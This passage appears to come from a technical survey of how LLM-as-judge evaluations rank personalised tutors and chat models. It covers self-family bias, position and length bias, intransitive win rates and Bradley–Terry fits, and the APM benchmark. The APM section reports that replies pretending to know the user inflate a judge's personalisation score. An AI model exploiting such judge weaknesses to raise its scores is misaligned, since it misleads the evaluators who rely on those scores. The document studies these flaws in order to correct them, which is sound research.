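Familiarity may explain part of the effect. Text from a judge's own family was easier for it to predict, with tokens given about twice the probability on average. When Awuni and colleagues included this predictability in their statistical model, the family effect shrank by 61%. That doesn't prove that familiarity caused the preference, because good answers may also be easier to predict.

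Swapping the order of the answers can hide a judge's preference for its own model family. If the verdict flips after the swap, the pair counts as half a win for each side, even if the judge also slightly preferred its own family. The average family effect was 21.1 points among pairs that didn't flip, compared with 6.7 for all pairs. The flips may therefore hide much of the effect, but 21.1 points isn't a corrected estimate, because the stable pairs are a selected group and Qwen supplied many more of them than Gemma.

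*Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also compared judges on the same models' output, and found the effect in some model families but not all. Large Gemma and Llama judges gave smaller models from their own families win rates 3.80 and 2.63 points higher than the other judges did, but a Qwen judge gave a model from its own family a win rate 2.78 points lower.

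A judge can favour its own answers even when they are weak. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical questions, judges ranked Qwen's answers first less than 1% of the time, but Qwen still ranked its own answers higher than the other judges did. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the bias, so most of it must come from the text.

Some apparent self-preference may be due to a lack of knowledge. A model that answered a question wrongly is likely to accept the same mistake when judging. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore compares how often a judge votes for its own wrong answer with how often it votes for a wrong answer from a similarly capable model, and counts only the excess as self-preference. This method needs questions with known answers, so it would be difficult to apply to most personalised conversations.

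### Gemini as a judge of Gemma-based tutors

Wan and colleagues built their tutors on Gemma, Google's family of open models, and used Google's Gemini as the judge. Related models often favour one another's text, but the results can't show whether Gemini favoured Gemma's, because every comparison is between two Gemma-based tutors.

Other studies provide only indirect evidence of how Gemini rates Gemma's writing. Awuni and colleagues found the largest family preference in Gemma, but didn't test Gemini or any other closed model. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), which studied judges that handle images as well as text, found relatively strong self-preference in Gemini 2.5 Pro.

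The shared base model offers some protection. A simple way to see this is to write the judge's preference for A over B as a sum:

$$\ln\frac{P(A\text{ wins})}{P(B\text{ wins})} = (q_A-q_B)+(f_A-f_B)+\beta(\ell_A-\ell_B)\pm b$$

Here q is the quality of a conversation, f is the judge's preference for the model's family, ℓ is length, and b is the advantage of the favoured position. If A and B are equally recognisable as Gemma models, $f_A$ and $f_B$ are equal and cancel out, so even a strong preference for Gemma's writing would not favour either tutor.

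The judge's preference for familiar text may not cancel out completely between tutors, because training changes how a tutor writes. If one reward keeps a tutor's writing close to the original Gemma's and another moves it further away, the judge will favour the first. A researcher could check this by measuring how predictable each tutor's lessons are to a model from the judge's family.

Length bias doesn't cancel if the tutors write lessons of different lengths, and the Acc reward gives its tutor an incentive to prolong them. Position bias cancels only if each tutor's lessons appear first equally often. Even with a shared base model, overlap between training and judging may favour the baseline on teaching quality and the CURIO tutors on personalisation.

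The protection also does not extend to models outside the table. If Wan and colleagues added a Llama-based tutor, $f_A$ and $f_B$ would probably differ, and a preference for Gemma could affect every comparison between the new tutor and the other seven.

### Using several judges

A researcher can reduce the influence of any one judge by using several, but judges tend to make the same mistakes. In a labelling task with known answers, *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.391 between the errors of nine judges. The number of independent judges that would carry the same information is

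$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)r}$$

where k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation. With nine judges this gives 2.18. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise it above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 5.1% of the items, so even a unanimous verdict can be a shared error.

Results also depend on which models act as judges. Awuni and colleagues used a panel with one judge from each of their four model families as a reference. Replacing it with a panel in which one judge shared a family with one of the candidates changed the outcome of 18.5% of the comparisons. A single Gemma judge disagreed with the reference on 58.3%, and they attribute much of this disagreement to its tendency to pick the first answer. They also excluded a fifth family, Falcon, whose judge called a tie 88.5% of the time.

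For the tutoring table, a second judge from outside Google would be more informative than another version of Gemini. The researchers should report its win rates separately from Gemini's. If one judge gives a tutor a 70% win rate and the other gives it 40%, the 55% average looks like a narrow win, even though the judges disagree about which tutor is better.

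## Whether the ranking depends on the models compared

Readers usually turn a win-rate table into a ranking, but a ranking makes sense only if the results for different pairs are consistent with one another. They may not be, even if the judge is reliable on every pair. At a minimum, the results must be transitive, meaning that if model A beats B more than half the time and B beats C more than half the time, A also beats C more than half the time. When this fails, the three models form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, and no ranking agrees with all the results.

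A stronger form of transitivity also limits the size of the win rates. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, A must beat C at least 70% of the time, the larger of the two rates. Studies that rank models by their win rates over a single baseline rely on this form. When it holds, a model that beats another directly does at least as well as that model against any third model, so every baseline gives the same order, apart from ties. When it fails, the order can change with the baseline even if there are no cycles.

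The CURIO table breaks the stronger form. Acc beat the baseline, MTRLHF, in 92.09% of comparisons, and MTRLHF beat Ent in 55.70%, so Acc should have beaten Ent at least 92.09% of the time. It won 60.44%. (The 55.70% is one of the doubtful cells, but if the two tutors were really level, as the mirror cell implies, the minimum would be the same.)

### One strength score per model

Researchers often summarise a table with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model a single strength score s and calculates every win rate from the difference between two scores:

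$$P(A\text{ beats }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A-s_B)}}$$

Equal scores give a win rate of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Under the formula, odds also multiply along a chain. If A beats B at odds of 2 to 1 and B beats C at 3 to 1, A should beat C at 6 to 1, or 86% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model therefore implies the stronger form of transitivity, and it predicts an exact win rate for the third pair, whereas transitivity only sets a minimum.

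A single score assumes that a model is equally strong against every opponent and for every user. Three cells of the table in the July version of Wan and colleagues' paper are enough to test this. MTRLHF beat InfoGain 93.04% of the time, at odds of 13.4 to 1, and beat Ent 55.70% of the time, at 1.26 to 1. If the assumption held, dividing the first odds by the second would give Ent's odds against InfoGain, which come to 10.6 to 1, or a win rate of 91%. Ent's actual win rate in the table is 57.59%. With 316 independent comparisons per cell, sampling error puts the prediction between 87% and 95%, so chance can't explain the gap.

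The mixture of students can make the ranking depend on which models are compared. From best to worst, the order was MTRLHF, InfoGain, Ent for story students and Ent, MTRLHF, InfoGain for hands-on students. Ent beat InfoGain in 15% of comparisons for story students and in all of them for hands-on students, which averages to about 57.5%. The Bradley–Terry model fits each type of student well. From the other two pairs, it predicts that MTRLHF beats Ent 99% of the time with story students and that Ent beats InfoGain 99% of the time with hands-on students. Both actual figures were 100%.

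Even a judge that made no mistakes would produce the same misfit. Ent's results with the two types of student cancel out against almost any opponent, so its overall win rate stays near 50%. It won about 40% against Acc and 58% against InfoGain, even though Acc beat InfoGain every time.

Two equally common types of student can't produce a full cycle if each type's preferences fit the Bradley–Terry model. A then beats B overall only when A's leads in strength over B for the two types add up to more than zero. If this sum is positive for A over B and for B over C, it is also positive for A over C. Three types can produce a cycle. Suppose a third of students rank three tutors A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Every student has a consistent ranking, but A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each with two-thirds of the students.

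### A chain that the two types don't explain

The April version of the CURIO paper reports another three win rates that are inconsistent with each other. Acc beat InfoGain 65.25% of the time, and InfoGain beat the baseline 74% of the time. Acc should therefore have beaten the baseline at least 74% of the time, or 84% under the Bradley–Terry model, but it did so only 63% of the time.

Splitting the students by type doesn't remove the inconsistency. With story students alone, Acc beat InfoGain 84.5% of the time and InfoGain beat the baseline 66.5% of the time. From those rates, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that Acc would beat the baseline 92% of the time, but Acc won only 66.5%. Perhaps the results depend on some other grouping, such as the lesson topic. The judge may also have applied different criteria to different pairs, such as the amount of storytelling when both tutors told stories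 and the tutor's attentiveness when only one did.

Uneven lesson quality could also cause it, without any grouping or fault in the judge. Suppose each of three tutors has three equally likely lessons, and the judge always picks the lesson with more points.

| Tutor | Points for its three lessons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 4, 9 | Beats B in 5 of 9 pairings |
| B | 1, 6, 8 | Beats C in 5 of 9 pairings |
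| C | 3, 5, 7 | Beats A in 5 of 9 pairings |

The judge ranks all nine lessons consistently, but the tutors still form a cycle. Researchers therefore can't tell from win rates for whole models whether a judge is inconsistent, and have to compare three particular conversations with one another instead.

### Cycles among single answers

Xu and colleagues ran this test on general instructions, using 20 models' answers to the 805 instructions in AlpacaEval, with GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo as judges. They gave each judge every pair of answers twice in each order and averaged the probabilities it assigned to each answer. They counted an average between 47.5% and 52.5% as a tie.

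For each instruction, they then checked whether the verdicts on three models' answers contradicted one another. They counted full cycles and also contradictions that involve ties, such as A tying with B and B with C while A beats C. The table gives the share of instructions with a contradiction for four sets of three models, first with the tie rule and then without it.

| Models compared | GPT-4-Turbo | Without ties | GPT-3.5-Turbo | Without ties |
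|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large gaps throughout | 3.98% | 0.25% | 21.37% | 1.12% |
| One far ahead, two close | 5.96% | 1.24% | 22.48% | 0.25% |
| Two close, one far behind | 3.98% | 0.99% | 22.86% | 1.86% |
| All three close | 8.45% | 2.86% | 20.87% | 1.99% |

GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts were least consistent when the models being compared were close. GPT-3.5-Turbo looks much worse with the tie rule, but about the same without it. It mostly chose responses by their position, so averaging its preferences over the two orders left many of them near 50%, where small differences decide whether a result counts as a tie.

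Order effects also account for nearly all of GPT-4-Turbo's contradictions. In the set of three close models, its preferences on all three pairs stayed the same after an order swap for 217 instructions, and only one of these produced a contradiction. The other 588 instructions produced 67. Xu and colleagues argue that position bias isn't the only cause and that judges' criteria may be circular, but a single case is weak evidence for that.

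When a prompt asked GPT-4-Turbo to explain its reasoning first, the number of instructions with stable preferences rose from 217 to 301, but the number with contradictions also rose, from 68 to 153. An order swap therefore cannot replace a test of transitivity.

Averaging the results over all the instructions removed every three-model cycle among the 20 models. When Xu and colleagues simulated a smaller test by keeping one randomly chosen result for each pair, at least one cycle appeared, in which Qwen1.5-72B beat Yi-34B, Yi-34B beat Claude 3 Opus, and Claude 3 Opus beat Qwen1.5-72B.

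The ranking changed with the choice of baseline model. Xu and colleagues used each of the 20 models as the baseline in turn, which gave 20 rankings. Only 20% of the models kept the same position in all of them. On average, a pair of rankings had 61% of the models in the same position.

This measure is strict because one swap between neighbours changes the rank of two models. Some swaps must also be due to chance, since four of the models had win rates between 21.4% and 22.6% against AlpacaEval's usual baseline. The paper's own example of a misfit with the Bradley–Terry model is mild. GPT-4-Turbo was level with GPT-4o, which beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time. Under Bradley–Terry, GPT-4-Turbo should also have beaten Claude 68% of the time, but it won 72%. That result still satisfies the stronger form of transitivity, and its four-point gap from the prediction is small compared with the 33-point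 gap in the CURIO cells.

### How much all pairs improve the ranking

Xu and colleagues also fitted Bradley–Terry scores to all 190 pairs of models and compared the resulting ranking with the one from people's votes on Chatbot Arena. We can calculate from their rank correlations how many pairs each method ranked in the opposite order to people's votes.

| Method | Without length control | With length control |
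|---|---|---|
| One baseline | 35 of 190 | 17 of 190 |
| All pairs | 30 of 190 | 13 of 190 |

Comparing every pair of models corrected the order of four or five pairs, while controlling for length corrected 17 or 18. Both help, but a researcher with one baseline and no length control should start with the length control, because it needs no new verdicts from the judge.

Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) found an even smaller average gain from comparing all pairs of models instead of using a single baseline. For *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, they compared 22 models on 750 prompts with five judges, a total of 866,250 judgments, and tried every model as the baseline. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the ranking from all pairs had a correlation of 0.495 with the human ranking, while rankings from a single baseline averaged 0.480.

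The averaged results varied widely between baselines. Replacing the worst baseline with the best raised the correlation with the human ranking by 0.18 to 0.31, depending on the judge. By comparison, the correlations for the best and worst judges differed by 0.18 when they compared all pairs. The best single baselines gave higher correlations than comparing all pairs, but a researcher can't identify them without a human ranking. The main advantage of comparing all pairs is that the ranking doesn't depend on a single baseline that may be bad.

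Very strong and very weak models made poor baselines. OpenAI's o3 beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts, so comparisons with o3 on those prompts can't be used to rank the other models. Don-Yehiya and colleagues therefore recommend using a mid-ranked model as the baseline.

In a personalisation study, a model with a win rate near 50% isn't necessarily a useful baseline. Ent's overall results look average, but win rates against it would mostly reflect which type of student was in the conversation. The win rates of Acc and InfoGain differ by 85 points against MTRLHF but by only 18 points against Ent.

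### Contradictions that come from near-ties

Later studies agree that judges contradict themselves but differ on how much it matters. *TrustJudge* found that most contradictions involve ties. With a Llama judge, combining the probabilities from both presentation orders and choosing the most probable verdict reduced the contradiction rate from 15.22% to 4.40%.

Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, argue that many of these contradictions are reasonable. If A is slightly better than B, and B slightly better than C, a judge may be unable to separate A from B or B from C but still rank A above C. They tested six judges on 200 school texts, which teachers had compared for ease of reading, and on 200 graded student essays. None of the 12 tests contained a full cycle. They treated any verdict that changed with the order of the pair as a tie, which makes cycles hard to find, but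 their definition is close to the one Xu and colleagues used.

Contradictions were also a poor guide to whether a judge's ranking matched the human one. On the school texts, Gemma 3 4B gave contradictory judgements on 27% of sets of three and GPT-5.4-nano on 11%, but their rankings correlated about equally well with the teachers' ranking, at 0.68 and 0.69. Across the 12 tests, judges with fewer contradictions tended to rank more accurately, with a correlation of −0.61. This wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, though 12 tests are too few to rule out a moderate relationship. Consistency on pairs that people considered far apart was a much better guide, with a correlation of 0.90.

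*ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the highest published rate, 67.96% for Qwen2.5-Max, but uses a much broader count. The rate is the share of answers that belong to any loop of preferences, where a tie counts as a preference in both directions. If a judge ranks seven answers correctly but ties each with its immediate neighbours, all seven belong to one loop, and the rate is 100% even though there are no full cycles.

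Yu and colleagues also trained a smaller judge on preferences after filtering out the contradictory ones. Its rate was 50.50%, compared with 64.28% after training on the unfiltered data, but its agreement with people was only 0.6 points higher. This supports Brocai and Becker's view that removing contradictions does little for accuracy.

### The cost of each design

Comparing every other model with a single baseline takes one batch of comparisons per model, while a full table takes one per pair. Xu and colleagues propose a tournament called SWIM, which needs fewer batches than a full table. They first compare a new model with one chosen at random from the M models already ranked. They then calculate the new model's Bradley–Terry score, compare it with the model whose score is now closest, and repeat these two steps until it has faced about log₂ M opponents. The table shows how many batches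 each design needs, with the SWIM counts based on the published procedure.

| Models | One baseline | SWIM | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 6 | 12 | 21 |
| 20 | 19 | 65 | 190 |
| 100 | 99 | 567 | 4,950 |

SWIM's ranking agreed with the human ranking almost as well as the ranking from comparing every pair of models did. SWIM saves many comparisons on a large leaderboard, but only nine batches of them in a study the size of CURIO.

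Other studies use similar designs. *PsychePass* (2026), which compares models as therapists, uses a four-round Swiss tournament that pairs models with similar records. Its ranking was highly consistent with the ranking from comparing every pair, at about half the cost. *DR-Arena* (2026) also runs four Swiss rounds, but it ranks only six research agents, so it uses 12 of the 15 possible pairings and saves little. *Decentralized Arena* (2025) uses binary search to find a new model's approximate rank, then adds comparisons with the models ranked near it.

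These tournaments choose opponents by a single score or record, which can mislead when models suit different users. InfoGain would look nearly equal to Ent if it played Ent first, with a 42% win rate, but it would drop straight to the bottom if it played MTRLHF first, with a 7% win rate. Later matches may correct a bad start, but a tournament with few rounds has few of them.

Even a ranking from all pairs depends on which models are compared. When every pair has the same number of comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model ranks models by their average win rates. In the April version of the CURIO table, DiffAcc averaged 56.5% against its five opponents and Acc averaged 55.3%. DiffAcc led because it beat the baseline, the weakest tutor, by a large margin. Without the baseline, Acc averages 53.4% and DiffAcc 51.8%, so the two change places even though the verdicts on the remaining pairs are the same.

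When the leading models are close, their order can also depend on very few verdicts. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) searched for small sets of verdicts whose removal would change the top of a Bradley–Terry ranking. Removing two of 57,477 verdicts was enough on Chatbot Arena, and removing 40 of 2,400 was enough on MT-Bench with an automated judge. Removing the same number at random would be far less likely to change the order at the top.

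### What a baseline column leaves out

Some papers report only win rates over the baseline. This is enough to tell whether a new method improves on an existing one, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend it for that purpose, provided that nobody draws conclusions about the other pairs. CURIO's baseline column can show that a reward improved personalisation, but not which reward is best. In the April version, DiffAcc was 12 points ahead of Acc in this column but won only 50.25% of their direct comparisons.

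A reader also can't tell from the baseline win rates alone whether a single score per model is adequate. With seven tutors, including the baseline, the Bradley–Terry model has six adjustable differences in strength, so it can fit the six baseline win rates exactly, whatever they are. Only results from the other 15 pairs could show that a single score is inadequate.

Reporting the baseline column separately for each type of user would recover some of this information without any new comparisons. From the overall column, we predicted that Ent would beat InfoGain 91% of the time. With story students, Ent never beat the baseline and InfoGain occasionally did, so Ent should almost never beat InfoGain. With hands-on students, the same calculation gives Ent a win rate of about 99% against InfoGain. The average of the two predictions is about 50%, much closer to the actual win rate of 57.59%.

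## A benchmark that separates personalisation from general quality

A ranking of personalised dialogue models is useful only if the judge's verdicts reflect personalisation. A judge might instead prefer a reply because it is better written or sounds as if it came from someone who knows the user. Spohn, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *APM*, tested a judge for both problems and then designed a benchmark in which such biases cancel out on average.

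### Personalisation scores for models that know nothing about the user

For the judge test, Spohn and colleagues took 100 prompts from UltraChat, a collection of general chat conversations. A Qwen model with 27 billion parameters answered each prompt three times, once with no special instructions, once told to write as if it knew the user well, and once told to be warm. It received no information about any user. A smaller Qwen model, with 0.8 billion parameters, also answered each prompt with no special instructions.

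The judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. It rated each reply once for general quality and three times for personalisation. For the personalisation ratings it had either no information about the user, a randomly drawn list of the user's attributes, or a description of a fictional person.

| Reply | Quality | Personalisation, no user information | Personalisation, attributes | Personalisation, fictional person |
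|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large model | 8.06 | 1.90 | 4.87 | 0.81 |
| Small model | 4.98 | 1.55 | 3.41 | 0.68 |
| Large model, acting as if it knew the user | 6.46 | 8.89 | 5.48 | 1.78 |
| Large model, warm | 7.62 | 3.92 | 5.56 | 1.10 |

No reply was adapted to anyone, so a good measure of personalisation would give all four rows about the same score. When the judge had no information about the user, pretending to know them raised the score from 1.90 to 8.89, because the judge had no way to detect the pretence. The judge with a description of a person could have checked the replies against it, but pretending still raised the score from 0.81 to 1.78.

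The last two scores need care because an average of 0.81 is impossible on the stated scale of 1 to 10. The judge must have given some zeros, or the averages were calculated differently. Both scores are also very low. The judge with a description mostly detected that the replies didn't fit the person, and the pretence gained about one point.

The small model scored 16% to 30% below the large one on the three personalisation measures, probably because the large model writes better. Better replies do serve most users better, whoever they are, but writing them isn't the same as adapting to the individual user. A researcher who compared the two models on these measures would wrongly conclude that the large one was better at personalising.

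The pretending model had lower general quality (6.46 against 8.06), so quality can't explain the effect of pretending. The judge seems to have rewarded the model for sounding as if it knew the user. A personalisation method could therefore raise its score without learning anything about the user, either by improving the writing or by making the model sound more familiar with them.

### Single traits and a random mapping

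In Arbitrary Preference Mapping (APM), the judge rates how strongly a reply shows a single stylistic trait, such as being elaborate, casual or persuasive, on a scale from 1 to 10. It never rates personalisation. Neither end of the scale is better in itself, and the benchmark randomly assigns which traits each user likes.

Each simulated user has an attribute vector $\mathbf{a}_u$, with one entry for each of N writing-style attributes. The entry for "enthusiastic" is +1 if the user writes enthusiastically, −1 if the user writes in the opposite way, and 0 if the attribute plays no part. The main experiments use ten attributes, and each user has one nonzero entry. A language model creates the user's messages by rewriting neutral UltraChat prompts in the style given by that entry. The personalised model receives the messages but not the vector.

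The mapping matrix $\mathbf{C}$ turns attributes into preferences. It has a row for each of the M response traits and a column for each attribute, and its entry $C_{ji}$ says how much attribute i makes a user like trait j. The user's preferences are

$$\mathbf{p}_u = \mathbf{C}\,\mathbf{a}_u$$

where a positive entry means that the user wants the trait and a negative one that the user wants to avoid it. In the main experiments, the matrix links each attribute to exactly one of ten traits, with a random sign. Enthusiastic users might want persuasive replies under one mapping and replies that aren't casual under the next.

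If $J_j(y)$ is the judge's score for trait j in reply y, the reward is

$$r = \sum_j p_{u,j}\,J_j(y) = \sum_{j,i} C_{ji}\,a_{u,i}\,J_j(y)$$

A user who wants persuasive replies therefore gives a reward equal to the persuasiveness score, and one who dislikes them gives minus that score.

The mapping stays the same within a run, so a personalisation method can learn it. The method tries replies on 4,000 training users and receives each user's scores, but not the mapping itself. It then has to reply to 1,000 new users, given only two earlier prompts from each.

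APM's random mapping makes stereotypes as likely to be wrong as right. Without it, a model could do well by relying on stereotypes. *PersonaMem-v2* (2025) found that models' accuracy dropped when a user's preference went against the stereotype for that kind of person.

### Why a generic model has an expected reward of zero

The proof starts from the reward written as a sum of terms $C_{ji}\,a_{u,i}\,J_j(y)$. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so it's enough to show that each term averages to zero over the mappings the researchers might draw.

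They draw the mapping without looking at the user, the prompt or the reply. A generic model, for its part, writes its reply without any knowledge of the mapping. The entry $C_{ji}$ is then independent of everything else in the term, and the average of the product splits into two factors:

$$E[C_{ji}\,a_{u,i}\,J_j(y)] = E[C_{ji}]\;E[a_{u,i}\,J_j(y)]$$

Because the signs are random, $E[C_{ji}]$ is zero. Each term is therefore zero, and so is the expected reward. This holds for any $J_j$, however the judge is biased.

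Spohn and colleagues state the theorem for models that ignore the user's history, but the proof only requires the reply to be independent of the mapping. A model that detects from the history that the user is anxious and answers gently will still average zero unless it has learned from the training users what anxious people want under this mapping.

The proof doesn't cover a model that ignores individual users but has learned from the training feedback that one style is popular, because its replies do depend on the mapping. This would be the APM equivalent of a tutor that gives every student hands-on activities. If each attribute and its opposite are equally common, the model gains nothing, because its losses with one group cancel its gains with the other. With an unbalanced set of users, it could earn a positive reward without adapting to anybody.

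An average reward of zero doesn't guarantee a win rate of 50%. Suppose an entry of the matrix is +2 a third of the time and −1 otherwise. Its average is zero, but two users in three dislike the trait, so a reply that shows less of it wins two-thirds of the comparisons. To guarantee a win rate of exactly 50%, Spohn and colleagues add a symmetry condition, which requires that, for any given user, the preferences $\mathbf{C}\mathbf{a}_u$ have the same probability distribution as their opposites, $-\mathbf{C}\mathbf{a}_u$. Reversing all of a user's preferences swaps wins and losses. If both versions are equally likely, two generic models must win equally often, and counting ties as half a win gives exactly 50%. The signed mappings in the main experiments meet this condition.

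### A judge that likes long answers

A small example shows how the cancellation works. Suppose there are two user attributes, enthusiastic and anxious, and two response traits, elaborate and casual. A biased judge compares a long reply with a short one. A fair judge would give the long reply 7 for elaborate and 5 for casual, and the short reply 4 and 5. The biased judge adds two points to each of the long reply's scores, making them 9 and 7.

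If a judge with this bias gave one overall score, it would tend to favour the long reply regardless of the user. Under APM, an enthusiastic user is equally likely to have any of four preferences.

| The user wants replies that are | Reward, long reply | Reward, short reply | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elaborate | 9 | 4 | Long |
| Not elaborate | −9 | −4 | Short |
| Casual | 7 | 5 | Long |
| Not casual | −7 | −5 | Short |

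Both replies score zero on average and win half the time. The two extra points help the long reply when the user wants a trait and hurt it by the same amount when the user doesn't.

A model that has learned the mapping can send each user the reply that scores better. Its rewards are 9, −4, 7 and −5, which average 1.75. With the fair judge they would be 7, −4, 5 and −5, which average 0.75. So the bias can't make a generic model look personalised, but it can exaggerate the gain of a model that does adapt. Part of the exaggeration comes from users who want casual replies and get long ones. The judge scores the long replies as more casual than the short ones, though they aren't. APM also uses this judge for training feedback, so a method can learn the judge's mistakes about a trait along with the users' preferences.

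Other biases hide a real gain. If a judge gave every reply 9 out of 10 for the trait "elaborate", a model that worked out which users want detail would score no better on that trait than one that didn't. Spohn and colleagues therefore compared several judges before choosing one. They had each judge rate, from 1 to 10, how far a reply followed a trait and, separately, how far it avoided that trait. The two scores should add up to about 11, and one should fall as the other rises. The judge they chose did well on both checks and was fast.

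They also applied the cancellation to the replies from their first test, replacing a random half of the trait scores s with 11 − s. The four sets of replies then averaged between 5.40 and 5.52, close to the midpoint of 5.5. This confirms that the arithmetic works, but a judge that gave random marks would also have produced averages near 5.5. The evidence that the judge can recognise the traits comes from the main results, where models that knew the user's preference scored well above the baseline.

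### How well the personalisation methods did

Spohn and colleagues tested three ways of adapting a model. Routing trains a small classifier to predict, from the user's earlier prompts, which trait matters most to the user and whether they want it or want to avoid it. The prediction becomes an instruction to the language model, such as "be persuasive" or "avoid being persuasive". Retrieval finds the three most similar training users and adds to the prompt either replies they liked and disliked or summaries of their preferences. The soft-prompt method turns the user's history into a list of numbers, which the model receives in place of an ordinary word and is trained to use.

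The win-loss ratio is the number of users for whom the personalised reply scored higher than a generic one, divided by the number for whom it scored lower. A ratio of R means that the personalised model won a share R/(1 + R) of the cases that were not ties. The table gives the average ratios over ten random mappings, with the share in brackets.

| Method | Llama, 8 billion parameters | Qwen, 27 billion parameters |
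|---|---|---|
| No personalisation | 1.01 (50%) | 1.04 (51%) |
| Retrieval, examples | 0.99 (50%) | 1.17 (54%) |
| Retrieval, summaries | 0.98 (49%) | 1.16 (54%) |
| Soft prompts | 1.00 (50%) | not reported |
| Routing | 1.40 (58%) | 1.79 (64%) |
| Routing, told the true preference | 1.64 (62%) | 2.88 (74%) |

Routing's ratio of 1.79 had a standard deviation of 0.19 across the ten mappings, so the standard error of the average is about 0.06 and routing is clearly ahead of a generic model. Retrieval's gain over the non-personalised model on Qwen is small but probably real, since it is more than three standard errors. Soft prompts showed no significant gain, but the results cover only Llama, where retrieval also failed, so they don't show which of the two methods is better.

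Retrieval helped only the larger model, so Spohn and colleagues suggest that retrieval is limited by how well the language model can interpret the retrieved examples and summaries. They attribute the failure of soft prompts partly to the text encoder, which mostly captures the subject of a message. It produces similar representations for two users who ask about gardening, even if one is curt and the other effusive.

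Even a model that knew the user's true preference won only 74% of the decided cases on Qwen, because many prompts ask for a short fact and leave little room for style, and a generic reply sometimes suits the user by chance. A win-to-loss ratio of 1.79 is therefore better than it looks, since a model that guessed every preference correctly and had the same instructions would get 2.88.

The ratio also depends heavily on the set-up. With one earlier prompt per user instead of two, routing's ratio fell to 1.52, and with four it rose to 2.21. With 500 training users instead of 4,000, it was 1.23. With only two attributes and two traits, it reached 4.61, because there were far fewer preferences to choose from. Two APM ratios can be compared only if these settings are the same.

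The APM reward doesn't measure correctness, and a wrong answer in the right style earns the full reward, so Spohn and colleagues ran separate tests of quality. On Qwen, routing lowered accuracy from 57.5% to 53.0% on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, and from 81.0% to 70.5% on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions. On a test of age bias, accuracy fell from 92.9% to 78.8%. They call the differences "generally small", but the last two seem too large for that description. CURIO's Acc tutor had a similar problem, with lessons that suited the student but taught less. Because APM separates adaptation from quality, researchers still have to measure quality another way.

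### Random preferences and real ones

Real preferences aren't random. Gârbacea and colleagues found that the topics and writing style of people's prompts help to predict which models they prefer. In *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset* (2025), users tended to prefer chatbots whose style they felt was similar to their own. The correlation was strong when users rated the similarity themselves and weak when third parties did, so people may have felt similar to a chatbot partly because they liked it. But if mirroring a user's style does help, APM won't measure that benefit, or the benefit of any other sensible guess a model makes before it has had feedback.

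The benchmark is therefore a good test of whether a method can learn an unfamiliar link between how people write and what they want. It is a weaker test of how satisfied real users would be. A method that is slow to learn new links but makes good guesses about people could do badly in APM but still satisfy real users.

The simulated users' traits are also easier to infer than most people's. Spohn and colleagues compared the wording of prompts from different kinds of user and found the phrase "nervous about" more than 6,000 times as often in anxious users' prompts as in the comparison prompts. Tech-savvy users' prompts often contained the words "tech savvy". A real anxious person may just ask the same question twice, which a classifier trained on such explicit cues could miss. However, real users often write more than two messages, which would make their traits easier to infer.

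The cancellation holds only on average over mappings, so a single mapping can favour a generic model by chance. In practice the effect was small. The non-personalised Qwen averaged a ratio of 1.04, with a standard deviation of 0.08 across mappings. A researcher who tested a single mapping might therefore see a ratio of about 1.1 without any personalisation, which is close to what retrieval achieved. Testing more users under the same mapping wouldn't remove this uncertainty.

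### Other ways to control for quality

Researchers can also keep the replies fixed and change what the judge knows about the user. *UXBench Pro* (Hong, Lei and colleagues, 2026) did this with user profiles derived from the logs of a Chinese AI assistant, comparing replies written with the profile to replies written without it. A judge that didn't see the profile preferred the reply written without it in 62.5% of comparisons. That fell to 54.8% when the judge saw the profile. The replies were the same both times, so their general quality can't explain the 7.7-point drop.

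Scrambling the profile removed 57% of the shift, so about 4.4 points depended on the judge having the right profile and the other 3.3 came from showing it any profile at all. Even with the right profile, the judge preferred the unpersonalised reply slightly more often than not. The personalised replies did fit the user better, but not by enough to make up for whatever they had lost.

A common variant replaces the user's history with somebody else's, but this changes the subject matter as well as the person. *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic* (Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in a task where a model categorises news articles with the help of a user's past articles. The user's own history gave an accuracy 10.1 points higher than a random user's. The gap fell to 0.9 points when the other history consisted of different people's articles on the same topics and with similar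 text. Most of the apparent personalisation therefore came from topic. APM avoids this problem because a prompt's topic contains no information about the random mapping.

A third approach is to build pairs of replies that are equally good in general. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to write one reply that met a user's personal criteria and one that avoided them. Human annotators rated the first kind at least 4.84 out of 5 on the personal criteria and the second kind at most 1.49. General quality was high for both kinds but not equal. On questions about society and culture, for example, helpfulness averaged 4.97 for the first kind and 4.30 for the second.

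The best judge still picked the right reply in up to 75.9% of pairs without seeing any information about the user. Ma and colleagues attribute this to an overlap between what these users wanted and what most people like. A judge could therefore score well above 50% on this test without understanding individual users, whereas in APM the expected score for such a judge is known exactly.

### Judging one criterion at a time

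Several other studies split personalisation into criteria without randomising the preferences. In *PrefDisco*, Li, Bose and colleagues (2025) give each simulated user preferences for a particular problem, with weights that add up to 1. The judge grades how well the reply meets each preference, and the score is the weighted average. For example, if a patient gives empathy a weight of 0.7 and plain language 0.3, a reply graded 5 for empathy and 2 for plain language scores 4.1. They argue that grading against explicit criteria leaves less room for bias than judging by one overall impression.

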